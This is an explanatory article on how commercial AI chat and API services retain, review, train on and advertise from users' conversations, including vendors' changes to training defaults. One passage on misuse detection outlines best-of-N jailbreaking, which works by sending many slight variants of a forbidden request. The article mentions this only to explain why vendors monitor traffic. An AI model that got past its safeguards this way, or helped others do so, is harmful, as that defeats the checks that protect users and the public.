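# Data Retention, Training Opt-Outs and the Privacy of Conversations with Commercial AI Services

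## What happens to a message sent to a hosted AI model?

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its vendor controls, so using one means sending text to that vendor. People can type messages directly into services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and businesses can connect their own software to the same models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Either way, the vendor's computers must hold the text in readable form while the model produces its answer. What happens to the text after that depends on the contract, the user's settings, the features used and the law.

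People send commercial AI services medical questions, contracts, source code and personnel files. The vendor may store these prompts and the model's responses for a stated period after answering, which is called retention. It may also use the stored conversations to build or adjust later models, which is called training use. A vendor can retain a conversation for years without training on it.

### The path of one message

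If a clinic manager pastes in a patient's letter of complaint and asks for a draft reply, a copy may be saved on the manager's own computer before any vendor is involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves session transcripts on the user's disk in unencrypted plain text for 30 days by default so that the user can resume sessions, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* (May 2026). By default it also sends performance figures to Anthropic, without code or file paths, and error logs to Sentry, an outside error-tracking company.

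The model receives more than the sentence the manager typed. Microsoft's privacy documentation of May 2026 calls models "stateless", meaning that the models themselves don't store prompts or answers. The service therefore has to send the whole context with every request. This consists of the vendor's hidden instructions, descriptions of any tools, the application's own instructions, and then the conversation so far. The conversation includes attachments, so the model processes the patient's letter again with each follow-up question.

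Encryption protects all this from eavesdroppers on the network, but only until it reaches the vendor's entry servers, which a subcontractor may run. For requests to its dedicated US and EU addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region (November 2026). After decryption, software handles the text in readable form.

The copy of a conversation that users are least likely to know about is the abuse monitoring log, which holds prompts and responses for a limited time so that the vendor can detect and investigate harmful use. On OpenAI's API, the log may also contain the results of automated classifiers, and it is kept for up to 30 days by default. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models from its own data centres, may put a sample of a customer's prompts and answers into a separate store for human review, but only when its software finds signs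 of abuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (November 2026) allows flagged material to be kept for up to two years, even where the customer has an agreement that Anthropic will otherwise store nothing.

The machines that run the model keep a short-lived cache. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, and many requests begin with identical text, so vendors save the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. The cache stores these results as arrays of numbers, known as key-value tensors, rather than as words. OpenAI's caching guide of November 2026 sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for its recent models, so a short question on its own is not cached. Encrypted tensors can stay on the machine that ran the request for up to 24 hours. A developer can pay to have them kept for at least 12 hours, but this does not guarantee deletion before the 24 hours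 are up.

A cache can leak a little information even if it doesn't store the text of messages. Someone using an application can submit guesses, see which ones produce cache hits, and learn that matching text was sent before. OpenAI suggests that developers give each customer a separate cache key, which helps prevent this.

Other copies exist because a feature needs them to work. These copies, called application state, include uploaded files, saved threads and jobs that run overnight. How long they last varies widely, even within OpenAI's API. OpenAI keeps an answer produced in the background on disk for roughly ten minutes so the customer's program can collect it, and audio output for an hour. It keeps data from the Responses API, its general interface for building applications, for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. It keeps conversation objects until the customer deletes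 them. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once, for 29 days.

Services also store application state in places users would not expect. When a customer asks Claude to answer in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the template for up to 24 hours after its last use. It warns healthcare customers to keep patient details out of the template because templates lack the protections that prompts receive. For organisations that use Anthropic's Compliance API, a tool for supervising staff use, transcripts from programs such as Claude Code are kept for six years by default, compared with 30 days for the copy on the employee's own disk.

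If the assistant searches the web or consults a connected calendar or document store, part of the conversation may go to another company. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. OpenAI treats MCP servers as third-party services, and those services' own retention policies apply to the data sent to them. Anthropic likewise excludes third-party integrations from its no-storage arrangement and notes that when Claude fetches a web page, the page's publisher might keep a record of the request.

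Pressing the thumbs-down button on a response sends the vendor more than a rating. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, excluding raw content from connected services unless the user copied it into the chat. Claude Code's feedback command sends the full conversation history, including code, and gives users the option to open an issue in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub.

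Deleted data stays longest in backups, which vendors keep to guard against disasters. In an older post about its storage in general, Google Cloud said it usually took about two months to remove data from active systems and six months for it to expire from backups. These figures are not specific to AI services, but they show how data can remain in a data centre for months after it appears deleted on a user's screen.

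### Storage, training and reading

The privacy of a message sent to a hosted AI model depends on whether the vendor stores it, whether the vendor trains on it, and whether a person can read it.

The answers can differ widely depending on the settings of OpenAI's API, as they stood in November 2026. Under zero data retention, which requires approval, OpenAI stores no prompts or responses once a request is finished, with listed exceptions. If the clinic's own software sends the patient's letter under this arrangement and no exception applies, OpenAI keeps no copy, does not train on the letter and has nothing for its staff to read.

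OpenAI then notifies the clinic that a particular model is no longer eligible for that arrangement and falls under what it calls Private Retention. The only change is that OpenAI may now hold the letter in encrypted logs. It still excludes the content from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

Next, the clinic moves to the default settings. OpenAI still keeps the letter in a log and still does not train on it, but the letter is no longer excluded from human review. Finally, the clinic's account owner switches on feedback sharing, and a developer testing the letter in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, marks the answer as bad. The conversation up to that point, including files, goes to OpenAI, which may now train on it.

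A vendor cannot train on a message it never kept, or open it a week later, but it can keep a message without training on it. ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* confirms that switching it off does not delete any chats. If a user who has opted out later rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

Vendors rarely give a flat yes or no on whether people read users' messages, and instead list the conditions under which they can. Microsoft's reviewers can open only material that its monitoring has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval for each period of access. Automated review, which can itself involve a language model, happens whether or not a person reads the message. The human reader may also work outside the vendor. On Anthropic's business plans, according to its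 privacy centre, the customer organisation can access and export its users' conversation history, so an employee's most likely reader is the employer.

### Why vendors want the data

The most familiar reason for keeping users' messages is to improve the models. In *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026), OpenAI attributes gains in accuracy, general ability and safety to further training on users' conversations, and says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data beforehand. Training requires a great deal of text but, in principle, does not require knowing who wrote it.

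Detecting misuse requires looking across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless by itself. Anthropic argues that espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only in the pattern across requests. This is a good reason to keep recent traffic for a limited time, but it does not justify training on that traffic. It also leaves open how long the traffic should be kept and whether staff need to read it.

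Vendors store some data to provide features that users want, such as chat history and memory, which lets an assistant carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. If a clinic wants the assistant to remember its house style, the vendor has to store that information.

The remaining reason for keeping messages is legal, and it applies regardless of the user's choices. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats when the law requires it or to resolve disputes. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under zero data retention.

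### Consumer and commercial terms

Most vendors have two sets of terms. Consumer terms cover personal accounts, free or paid, and commercial terms cover business plans and the API. The type of account determines which terms apply, regardless of price or software. For example, a programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a paid personal subscription is under consumer terms, while a colleague who runs the same program with the company's API key is under commercial terms.

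The largest practical difference between personal and business accounts is whether the provider may train on conversations. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on those from business products unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same distinction. Personal account holders control training through a setting, and business data is excluded unless the customer joins a data-sharing programme.

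The two sets of terms also give the vendor different legal roles. The European Commission explains that, under European data protection law, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, while the processor, usually an outside company, processes it only on the controller's behalf. When someone uses Claude for personal purposes, Anthropic may act as controller, according to its *Privacy Policy*. When the clinic buys a business plan, the clinic is the controller and Anthropic is its processor. The clinic may then have to answer for Anthropic's breaches as well as its own, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Data controller or data processor*.

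The table compares four routes to a Claude model. It excludes the most capable models, for which Anthropic requires 30-day retention wherever they are offered. The fourth route is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many companies' models. Its storage entry is based on AWS's *Data retention* (November 2026), and all other entries are based on Anthropic's documentation of May and November 2026.

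| Route to the model | Anthropic's role | Does the vendor store the conversation? | Does Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account, free or paid | Controller | Yes: 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | If the user's setting is on |
| Business plan | Processor | Yes: the organisation sets the period for chats | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic's own API | Processor | 30 days as standard | Only if the customer opts in |
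| Amazon Bedrock | None: AWS is the processor | No, for a model such as Claude Opus 4.8 | No |

Anthropic's documents seem inconsistent about how long it retains API data. *Data usage*, written for Claude Code, gives 30 days as the standard period for API customers, while *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default. That statement appears in a passage about what individual features need to store, and Anthropic's settings screen labels the 30-day option "Standard data retention". A customer without a written zero-retention arrangement would be wise to assume 30 days.

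When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the data processor may be the cloud company or the model's developer. On Bedrock, AWS is the processor, and as of November 2026 it does not pass customers' content to the companies that make the models. But AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the processor and its retention policy applies. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI no access to prompts, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

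Small amounts of data can cross these boundaries too. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. As of May 2026, it does this even if the customer runs the model through Bedrock or Google. The check does not send the full address or the contents of the page, and an administrator can turn it off.

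## What do consumer chat services keep, and who can read it?

People with personal accounts cannot negotiate terms, so what happens to their chats depends on the vendor's defaults and the settings they change. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft train on personal conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot unless the user opts out. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it required existing Claude users to choose a training setting before they could continue using the service.

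### Defaults, switches and storage

The table compares these four services. The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* (November 2026) and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Gemini entries come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026), and the Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which is undated. The Copilot entries come from Microsoft's support pages for the older version of the app. Microsoft released a new version on 18 August 2026 and publishes separate privacy articles for it.

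| Service | Training default | Where the switch is | Storage with training on | Storage with training off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat | The same |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | User chooses | Privacy settings | Up to five years for de-identified training data | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
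| Gemini | On | "Keep activity", in Gemini Apps activity | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours |
| Copilot (older app) | On, except for some groups | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" | 18 months | The same |

Anthropic allows itself 30 days to erase a Claude chat after the user deletes it. Some summaries give 30 days as the storage period for Claude chats, but a chat that the user doesn't delete stays in the history.

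Opting out of training removes more features on Gemini than on the other services. With Keep activity off, new chats no longer appear in the user's saved activity, and Gemini loses access to connected services such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Someone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to leave on the setting that also permits training. Even with the setting off, Google can still anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services.

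A single setting rarely covers everything a vendor collects. OpenAI has a separate training control for voice conversations and another for the working environments of Codex, its programming assistant. Google doesn't train on the audio and video from Gemini's live conversations by default, but it trains on the written transcripts if the Keep activity setting is on.

Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether Copilot trains on consumer conversations by default. In its support FAQ, Microsoft says it does so unless the user has opted out or belongs to an excluded group. Those groups include people under 18, people not signed in, and users in six countries, among them Brazil and South Korea. In a March marketing article, Microsoft (2026) promises that Copilot will not train its foundational models on users' prompts or chat history without an explicit opt-in. The support pages are the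 safer guide because they tell users where to find the opt-out, which would be unnecessary if training were off by default.

Microsoft's support pages also conflict on whether opting out covers past conversations. In a December 2025 copy of its FAQ, Microsoft says that opting out applies to past, present and future conversations and takes effect within 30 days. On its privacy controls page, it promises only to exclude future conversations. Users who want older chats left out of training would do well to delete them as well as opt out.

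In May 2025, Meta AI offered the least control of the large services. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read its policies that month for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found no clear way to opt out of training. Meta also set no fixed storage period, saying it would keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests.

### Deletion and temporary chats

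When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and detached from the account, which can happen when the user allows training, and chats it keeps for security or legal reasons. A court order has required OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

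Deleting a ChatGPT conversation may not delete the files uploaded to it, because ChatGPT can save copies separately in a part of the account called Library. Someone who uploads a contract for a summary and then deletes the chat may still have the contract stored with OpenAI until they delete it from Library as well. OpenAI keeps files that a user adds to a custom version of ChatGPT, known as a GPT, until the user deletes that GPT.

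Anthropic won't use a deleted Claude chat to train future models, though it cannot take the chat out of a model it has already trained. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user then deletes it.

Temporary modes let users have one conversation outside the usual rules without changing their account settings. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, create memories or get used for training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. It uses them to answer the user, recover from system failures and guard against abuse. Anthropic doesn't train on Claude's incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training on other chats.

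Temporary chat modes are less private than their names suggest. In a temporary chat, ChatGPT can still use what it remembers about the user, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. A saved temporary chat becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may then train on it if the account's training setting is on. If the user talks to a custom GPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use it for its own purposes.

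### Who reads consumer chats

OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside contractors to open users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI logs each instance of access and requires people with access to complete security and privacy training. It also sends portions of some conversations to contractors who label data or do safety work.

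Google says its reviewers, who include contractors' staff, read a subset of chats and judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. They then suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. Turning off Keep activity stops this kind of review for future chats, but reviewers can still read those chats, as well as temporary chats, to protect Google, its users or the public.

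Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor for review, so the reviewer cannot see whose account it came from. After that, Google no longer treats the chat as part of the account's activity, so deleting that activity does not delete the reviewed copy.

Detaching the account also doesn't remove identifying details that the person typed. If the clinic manager from the previous section used a personal Gemini account, a reviewer who opened the letter would still see the patient's name. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats shared with them. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

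Microsoft uses software and people to review some Copilot conversations, both to improve the product and for safety. Users cannot opt out of human review because, Microsoft says, people have to investigate suspected breaches of its rules. Microsoft also works with outside research organisations, which may study conversation logs to learn, for example, how people search for extremist content. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training, and that it does not train on the contents of uploaded files.

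Giving feedback can expose a chat that the user had kept out of review. If a Gemini user submits feedback while the Keep Activity setting is off, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Trained teams review this data, and Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's ID before it uses feedback on Claude.

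People outside the vendor and its contractors can also see some consumer data. A parent who has linked a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own can receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (September 2026). Gemini users can build and share small applications with a feature called Canvas, and an application's creator can see whatever its users enter and save it elsewhere.

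### Flagged chats

Vendors store chats they suspect of breaking their usage policies under separate rules, which the user's settings do not change. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a Claude conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores its software assigned to the text for up to seven. An automated flag alone is enough for this longer storage, so a harmless conversation flagged by mistake could be kept for two years.

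Users can find out how long Anthropic might hold a flagged chat, but OpenAI and Google give no comparable figure for ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI may keep banned content, or the data of a banned account, to protect its services from fraud and abuse, and it sets no end date. The same exception covers temporary chats. Google reserves the right to keep some data longer for security and to prevent fraud or abuse, also without a stated limit.

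### The Stanford study of privacy policies

The best systematic comparison of consumer services is by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates, these six companies held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They did not study xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

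The team began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other policies covering the chatbot. It also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings. This produced 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

They then coded the documents by hand, marking each passage according to the practice it described. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law that all six companies must follow, and some came from European law. The researchers added categories for practices specific to AI, such as training on chats. One member of the team coded each document and another checked the work. They did not use language models for the coding because they considered the models unreliable.

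They concluded that all six companies train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the interface of its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon might use interactions to improve its AI models. For Anthropic, they took account of the change announced in August 2025, after they had collected the other policies. They noted that consumers have to opt out to get the privacy that business customers typically receive automatically.

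The study lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Its text also claims that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. The fixed periods it reports for Google and Anthropic do not support this. Google kept chats seen by reviewers for three years, and Anthropic kept training data for five.

The companies differed most on children. Microsoft said it did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not check ages when people created accounts. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not say whether they treated teenagers' chats differently. King and colleagues inferred that these three probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, which is a reasonable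 suspicion but rests on what the policies omit.

The same problem affects the study's wider conclusions. Companies often wrote that they "may" train on a kind of data, and the researchers assumed they did unless a policy expressly ruled it out. But a company might reserve a right it never uses. Policies also can't show how many chats human reviewers read, how well a company removes personal details, or whether it deletes chats on schedule. The account by Meta's contractors is better evidence about the removal of personal details than anything in the 28 documents.

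The paper also has some internal discrepancies. One table lists Google as offering a way to opt out of training, but according to the text, Google gave no clear way to do so. The same table lists Amazon as not allowing accounts for teenagers, but according to the text, it did. Because of these conflicts, and because the policies have changed since May 2025, the study is more reliable on the general pattern than on any single company's current rules.

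### Advertising based on chats

Some vendors now use conversations to choose which advertisements people see. When a vendor bases that choice on a person's past conversations, it has to keep those conversations connected to that person, which training does not require.

A user who has opted out of training may still see advertisements based on their chats. Microsoft states that turning off training in Copilot does not exclude conversations from use in advertising.

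OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had made them available in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription, but not on the more expensive personal plans or business plans. OpenAI does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies some of those accounts by estimating users' ages, partly from the general topics they discuss.

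According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ChatGPT selects advertisements using the current conversation and basic context such as the user's general location and language. It can also use past chats, saved memories and the advertisements the person has clicked or hidden, but only if personalisation is on. Turning personalisation off does not remove the advertisements.

Advertisers do not receive the chats. OpenAI gives them totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and says it never sells users' data to them. If a user chooses to message an advertiser through an advertisement, the advertiser sees those messages. OpenAI may also receive data from advertisers, such as purchases a person has made, and use it to measure whether its advertisements work.

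OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. To do this, its software has to recognise when a conversation is about one of these subjects. Temporary chats have no advertisements. People on the Free plan can also choose a version without them, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

In Europe, vendors must justify each use of personal data under data protection law. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, covers advertising. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of that policy, found that OpenAI relies on users' consent for personalised advertisements, which may draw on earlier chats. Generic advertisements use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. For these, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent.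 Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI will ask users before it begins personalising advertisements. In October, OpenAI still listed personalised advertisements as unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

Microsoft makes a similar division in its newer Copilot app, where people without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see advertisements. Generic advertisements are based on the most recent part of the current conversation, while personalised ones may use chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data that the user has chosen to share. In the older app, users who want personalised advertisements that don't draw on their Copilot chat history have to turn off personalisation of Copilot itself.

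Meta has used conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements since December 2025. Proton, which criticises the practice and sells privacy-focused alternatives to large technology firms' products, notes that these advertisements appear on Facebook and Instagram. A question to Meta's assistant can therefore affect what a person sees in a different app. As of October 2026, Google does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

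## When have vendors changed their training defaults?

Vendors have changed their training defaults in both directions since 2023, when OpenAI stopped training on API data by default. Anthropic and GitHub later began training on conversations from personal accounts, which they had previously excluded. Such a change is an opt-out reversal, in which a vendor starts to use conversations it had said it would not use by default. The term also covers cases where a user's earlier refusal stops having effect, as some ChatGPT users alleged in September 2026.

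### OpenAI's changes in 2023

Before March 2023, OpenAI could train on text that developers sent through its API unless they opted out. On 1 March it reversed that default, and it has since trained on API data only if the customer opts in. Slashdot's *OpenAI Will No Longer Use Customer Data To Train Its Models* reproduces a news report from that day, which links the change to criticism from developers and users. OpenAI also introduced a 30-day storage period for API data, with stricter arrangements for customers who needed them. Greg Brockman, its president, said that some of these announcements were not really changes.

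OpenAI kept training on by default for personal accounts. In April 2023 it gave ChatGPT users a single switch, labelled "Chat History & Training", so they had to give up their chat history to refuse training. An article carried by Techyes explains that new conversations no longer appeared in the history bar once a user turned the switch off. OpenAI promised a business subscription that would let customers keep their history without contributing to training, and it later separated the two controls for personal accounts.

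### Anthropic's change in August 2025

For more than two years, Anthropic was the main exception to training by default. heise online noted in *Opt-out required* that Anthropic had differed from its competitors by not training on consumer chats.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code on those accounts. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and make Anthropic's detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. According to OODAloop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*, Anthropic pointed to this announcement when a reporter asked what had prompted the change.

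Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training, citing model development and safety work. Five-year storage of conversations that users rate began with the same update.

Anthropic used one setting to control both training and the longer storage. Users who were willing to contribute to training but wanted their data removed within a month could do this only by deleting their chats.

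Anthropic excluded old chats from training unless the user resumed them. Suppose the clinic manager from the earlier sections had pasted a patient's letter into a personal Claude account in spring 2025, then allowed training that autumn. If the manager never returned to the chat, Anthropic would not train on the letter. If the manager asked one follow-up question in that chat, the letter would probably become eligible along with the question, because Anthropic's training data can include the whole conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Asking the question in a new chat would avoid this.

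Existing users originally had until 28 September to decide whether to allow training, but Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. Its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the new date as a minor update and gives no reason. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue, but they kept access if they refused training. New users chose when they signed up.

Anthropic exempted all customers under its commercial terms, which cover Claude for Work, its government and education plans, and the API, including access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

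### The design of Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic presented the choice to existing users in a pop-up window. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India describes the layout in *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025). The window was titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" and had a prominent "Accept" button, with a smaller switch for helping to improve Claude that was already set to on. Users could also press "Not now" and postpone the decision until the deadline.

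Someone who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch therefore agreed to the new terms, to training and to five years of storage.

Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice and told them they were always in control of the setting. Thurrott's *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Chat Transcripts* (2025) instead calls it training "by default" and an "invasion of privacy". Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms, Wheeler (2025) compared the old and new policies in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* and concluded that Anthropic had moved from opt-in to opt-out consent.

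Anthropic's description is partly accurate, since no existing user entered training without pressing a button on a screen that showed the switch, whereas a new ChatGPT account starts with training on. But the critics are right that people who pressed "Accept" without reading the screen were opted in, and those people had a good reason to press it, because they had to agree to the new terms to keep using Claude. Anthropic could have avoided most of the dispute by leaving the switch unset, or by offering two equally prominent buttons for training.

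Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement or its policy log for how many users left the switch on. That number would show how much the default mattered.

Anthropic has edited the announcement since publishing it. The page is still dated 28 August 2025 but gives the 8 October deadline, while Thurrott's report from the day of the announcement gives 28 September. A search index lists another edit on 14 October 2026. The opening text was the same after that edit, so there is no sign that Anthropic changed the policy then. The page's short description for search engines presents the change as letting users "opt in", as Anthropic has from the start.

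The policy log is a better guide to later changes. In an update that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic added details about connected apps and age checks for consumer accounts, and repeated that users control whether it trains on their conversations. As of March 2026, however, Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy, even if the user has refused training. Wheeler noticed the same exception in the 2025 policy.

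### Google, GitHub and LinkedIn

Google was already training on Gemini conversations by default when it changed its settings in September 2025. It renamed "Gemini Apps Activity" to "Keep Activity" and began using a sample of users' uploaded files, photos and videos to improve its services. The change applied to people who had left the old setting on, perhaps to keep their chat history. Google kept the setting off for those who had turned it off.

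GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a clearer reversal with its programming assistant, Copilot. Its documentation had told individual subscribers that it would not train AI models on their prompts, suggestions or code snippets. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on these, and on the code around the user's cursor, for Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect such data for product improvement remained opted out.

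GitHub said it would not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot reads code from it, and GitHub counts that code as interaction data. A freelancer with a personal subscription could therefore contribute parts of a client's private code to training without the client knowing.

LinkedIn is a social network more than a chat service, and it trains on members' posts and profiles. In September 2024, users noticed that a setting allowing LinkedIn to train content-writing models on their data was already on. LinkedIn had not yet updated its privacy policy to explain it. The company did not apply the setting in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and it suspended the training in the United Kingdom after the data protection regulator raised concerns. In November 2025 it extended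 training to Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong, again with an opt-out, and excluded private messages.

LinkedIn's experience in Europe suggests that an exemption based on where a person lives may only last until the vendor has satisfied the regulators.

### Disputes over wording at Zoom and Slack

Vendors have sometimes had to explain or withdraw terms after customers noticed them. Zoom revised its terms in March 2023, and in August readers noticed that they appeared to let it train AI on customers' data. On 7 August Zoom added a sentence promising not to train on audio, video or chat content without the customer's consent. This did not reassure people who join meetings hosted by someone else, because the host's organisation is the customer. Four days later Zoom said that it would not train its own or other companies' AI models on such content at all.

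Slack, a workplace messaging service, had a similar dispute in May 2024. It had written in its privacy principles that its systems analysed customers' messages and files to develop AI and machine-learning models. To opt out, an organisation had to have an administrator email Slack. After the passage spread online, Slack said that it used the data for models that recommend channels and emoji and rank search results, but not to train the language models behind its AI features. It rewrote the passage but kept the opt-out.

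Zoom gave up a right its terms had appeared to grant, while Slack mostly changed how it described what it was already doing. Customers could not tell from either company's original wording what it did with their data.

404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data* covers a related case that did not involve training. Optery, which removes people's personal data from other companies' databases, updated its terms to allow transfers of user data to OpenAI and turned them on by default. A privacy forum stopped recommending Optery, and the company made the transfers opt-in over a weekend. It probably reversed the default so quickly because its customers had come to it to reduce the spread of their data.

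Not every vendor has backed away from training on business customers' data. By September 2026, Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, had made training on customers' work the default and limited the full opt-out to its enterprise plan, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026).

### Did ChatGPT's training switch turn itself back on?

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported that ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" switch was on again after they had turned it off. The user who started the discussion had turned it off more than once and "made a careful note of when I did it" the last time. Another had turned it off the week before and found it on again that morning. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app.

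Several other users, particularly in the European Union, said their switch had stayed off for months or years, according to The AI Downside, a site that collects criticisms of AI. One commenter on Hacker News said they had never needed to reset it and that ChatGPT's advanced security option locks training off. Another, who no longer used ChatGPT, remembered the setting resetting often.

OpenAI responded to two separate complaints that week. The developer Edoardo Contente had argued that OpenAI's two ways of opting out, the switch in the app and a request in its privacy portal, made it seem that using only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that the company respects either choice. OpenAI's documentation supports this. His reply did not address whether the switch turns itself back on.

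An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion about resets that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy and goes well beyond its legal obligations, but did not explain the reports.

The evidence that the switch resets is weak. It consists of users' accounts of what they did and later saw, and people whose setting stayed off have less reason to post. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the original poster might have misremembered. Users could also have looked at a different account, or at one of OpenAI's separate training controls, such as the one for Codex.

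Users were also unusually suspicious of OpenAI at the time. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had accused it of misleading him about whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the training behind one of its mathematical proofs, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*. A Hacker News commenter wrote that Thom had acknowledged leaving the training setting on until 29 June. The dispute probably led many people to check their own setting for the first time in months. Some would then have found real faults, and others would have misremembered how they had left the setting.

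The AI Downside suggests that the switch might reset after some app updates, account changes or a return to the free plan. That would explain why only some users saw a reset, without OpenAI having intended it. Even an accidental reset would matter, because OpenAI could train on conversations held while the switch was on, and opting out again would not undo that training.

Dated screenshots from several accounts, taken before and after an update, would be much better evidence than recollections. If OpenAI records changes to each account's setting, it could check the complaints directly. A worried user can turn off the switch and also file the request in the privacy portal. OpenAI says either is enough, but the request takes little effort and doesn't depend on the switch staying off.

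### Exemptions, notice and old data

The table compares four changes that vendors carried through.

| Change | Who was exempt | How users learned of it | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Customers under commercial terms | Email and a pop-up that required an answer | Only chats that the user resumed |
| Google, 2025 | People who had turned the setting off | Announcement about three weeks ahead | Future uploads only |
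| GitHub, 2026 | Business and Enterprise plans; people who had already opted out | Announcement 30 days ahead | Only data from 24 April 2026 |
| LinkedIn, 2024 | Members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland | Users found a setting that was already on | Included existing posts and profiles |

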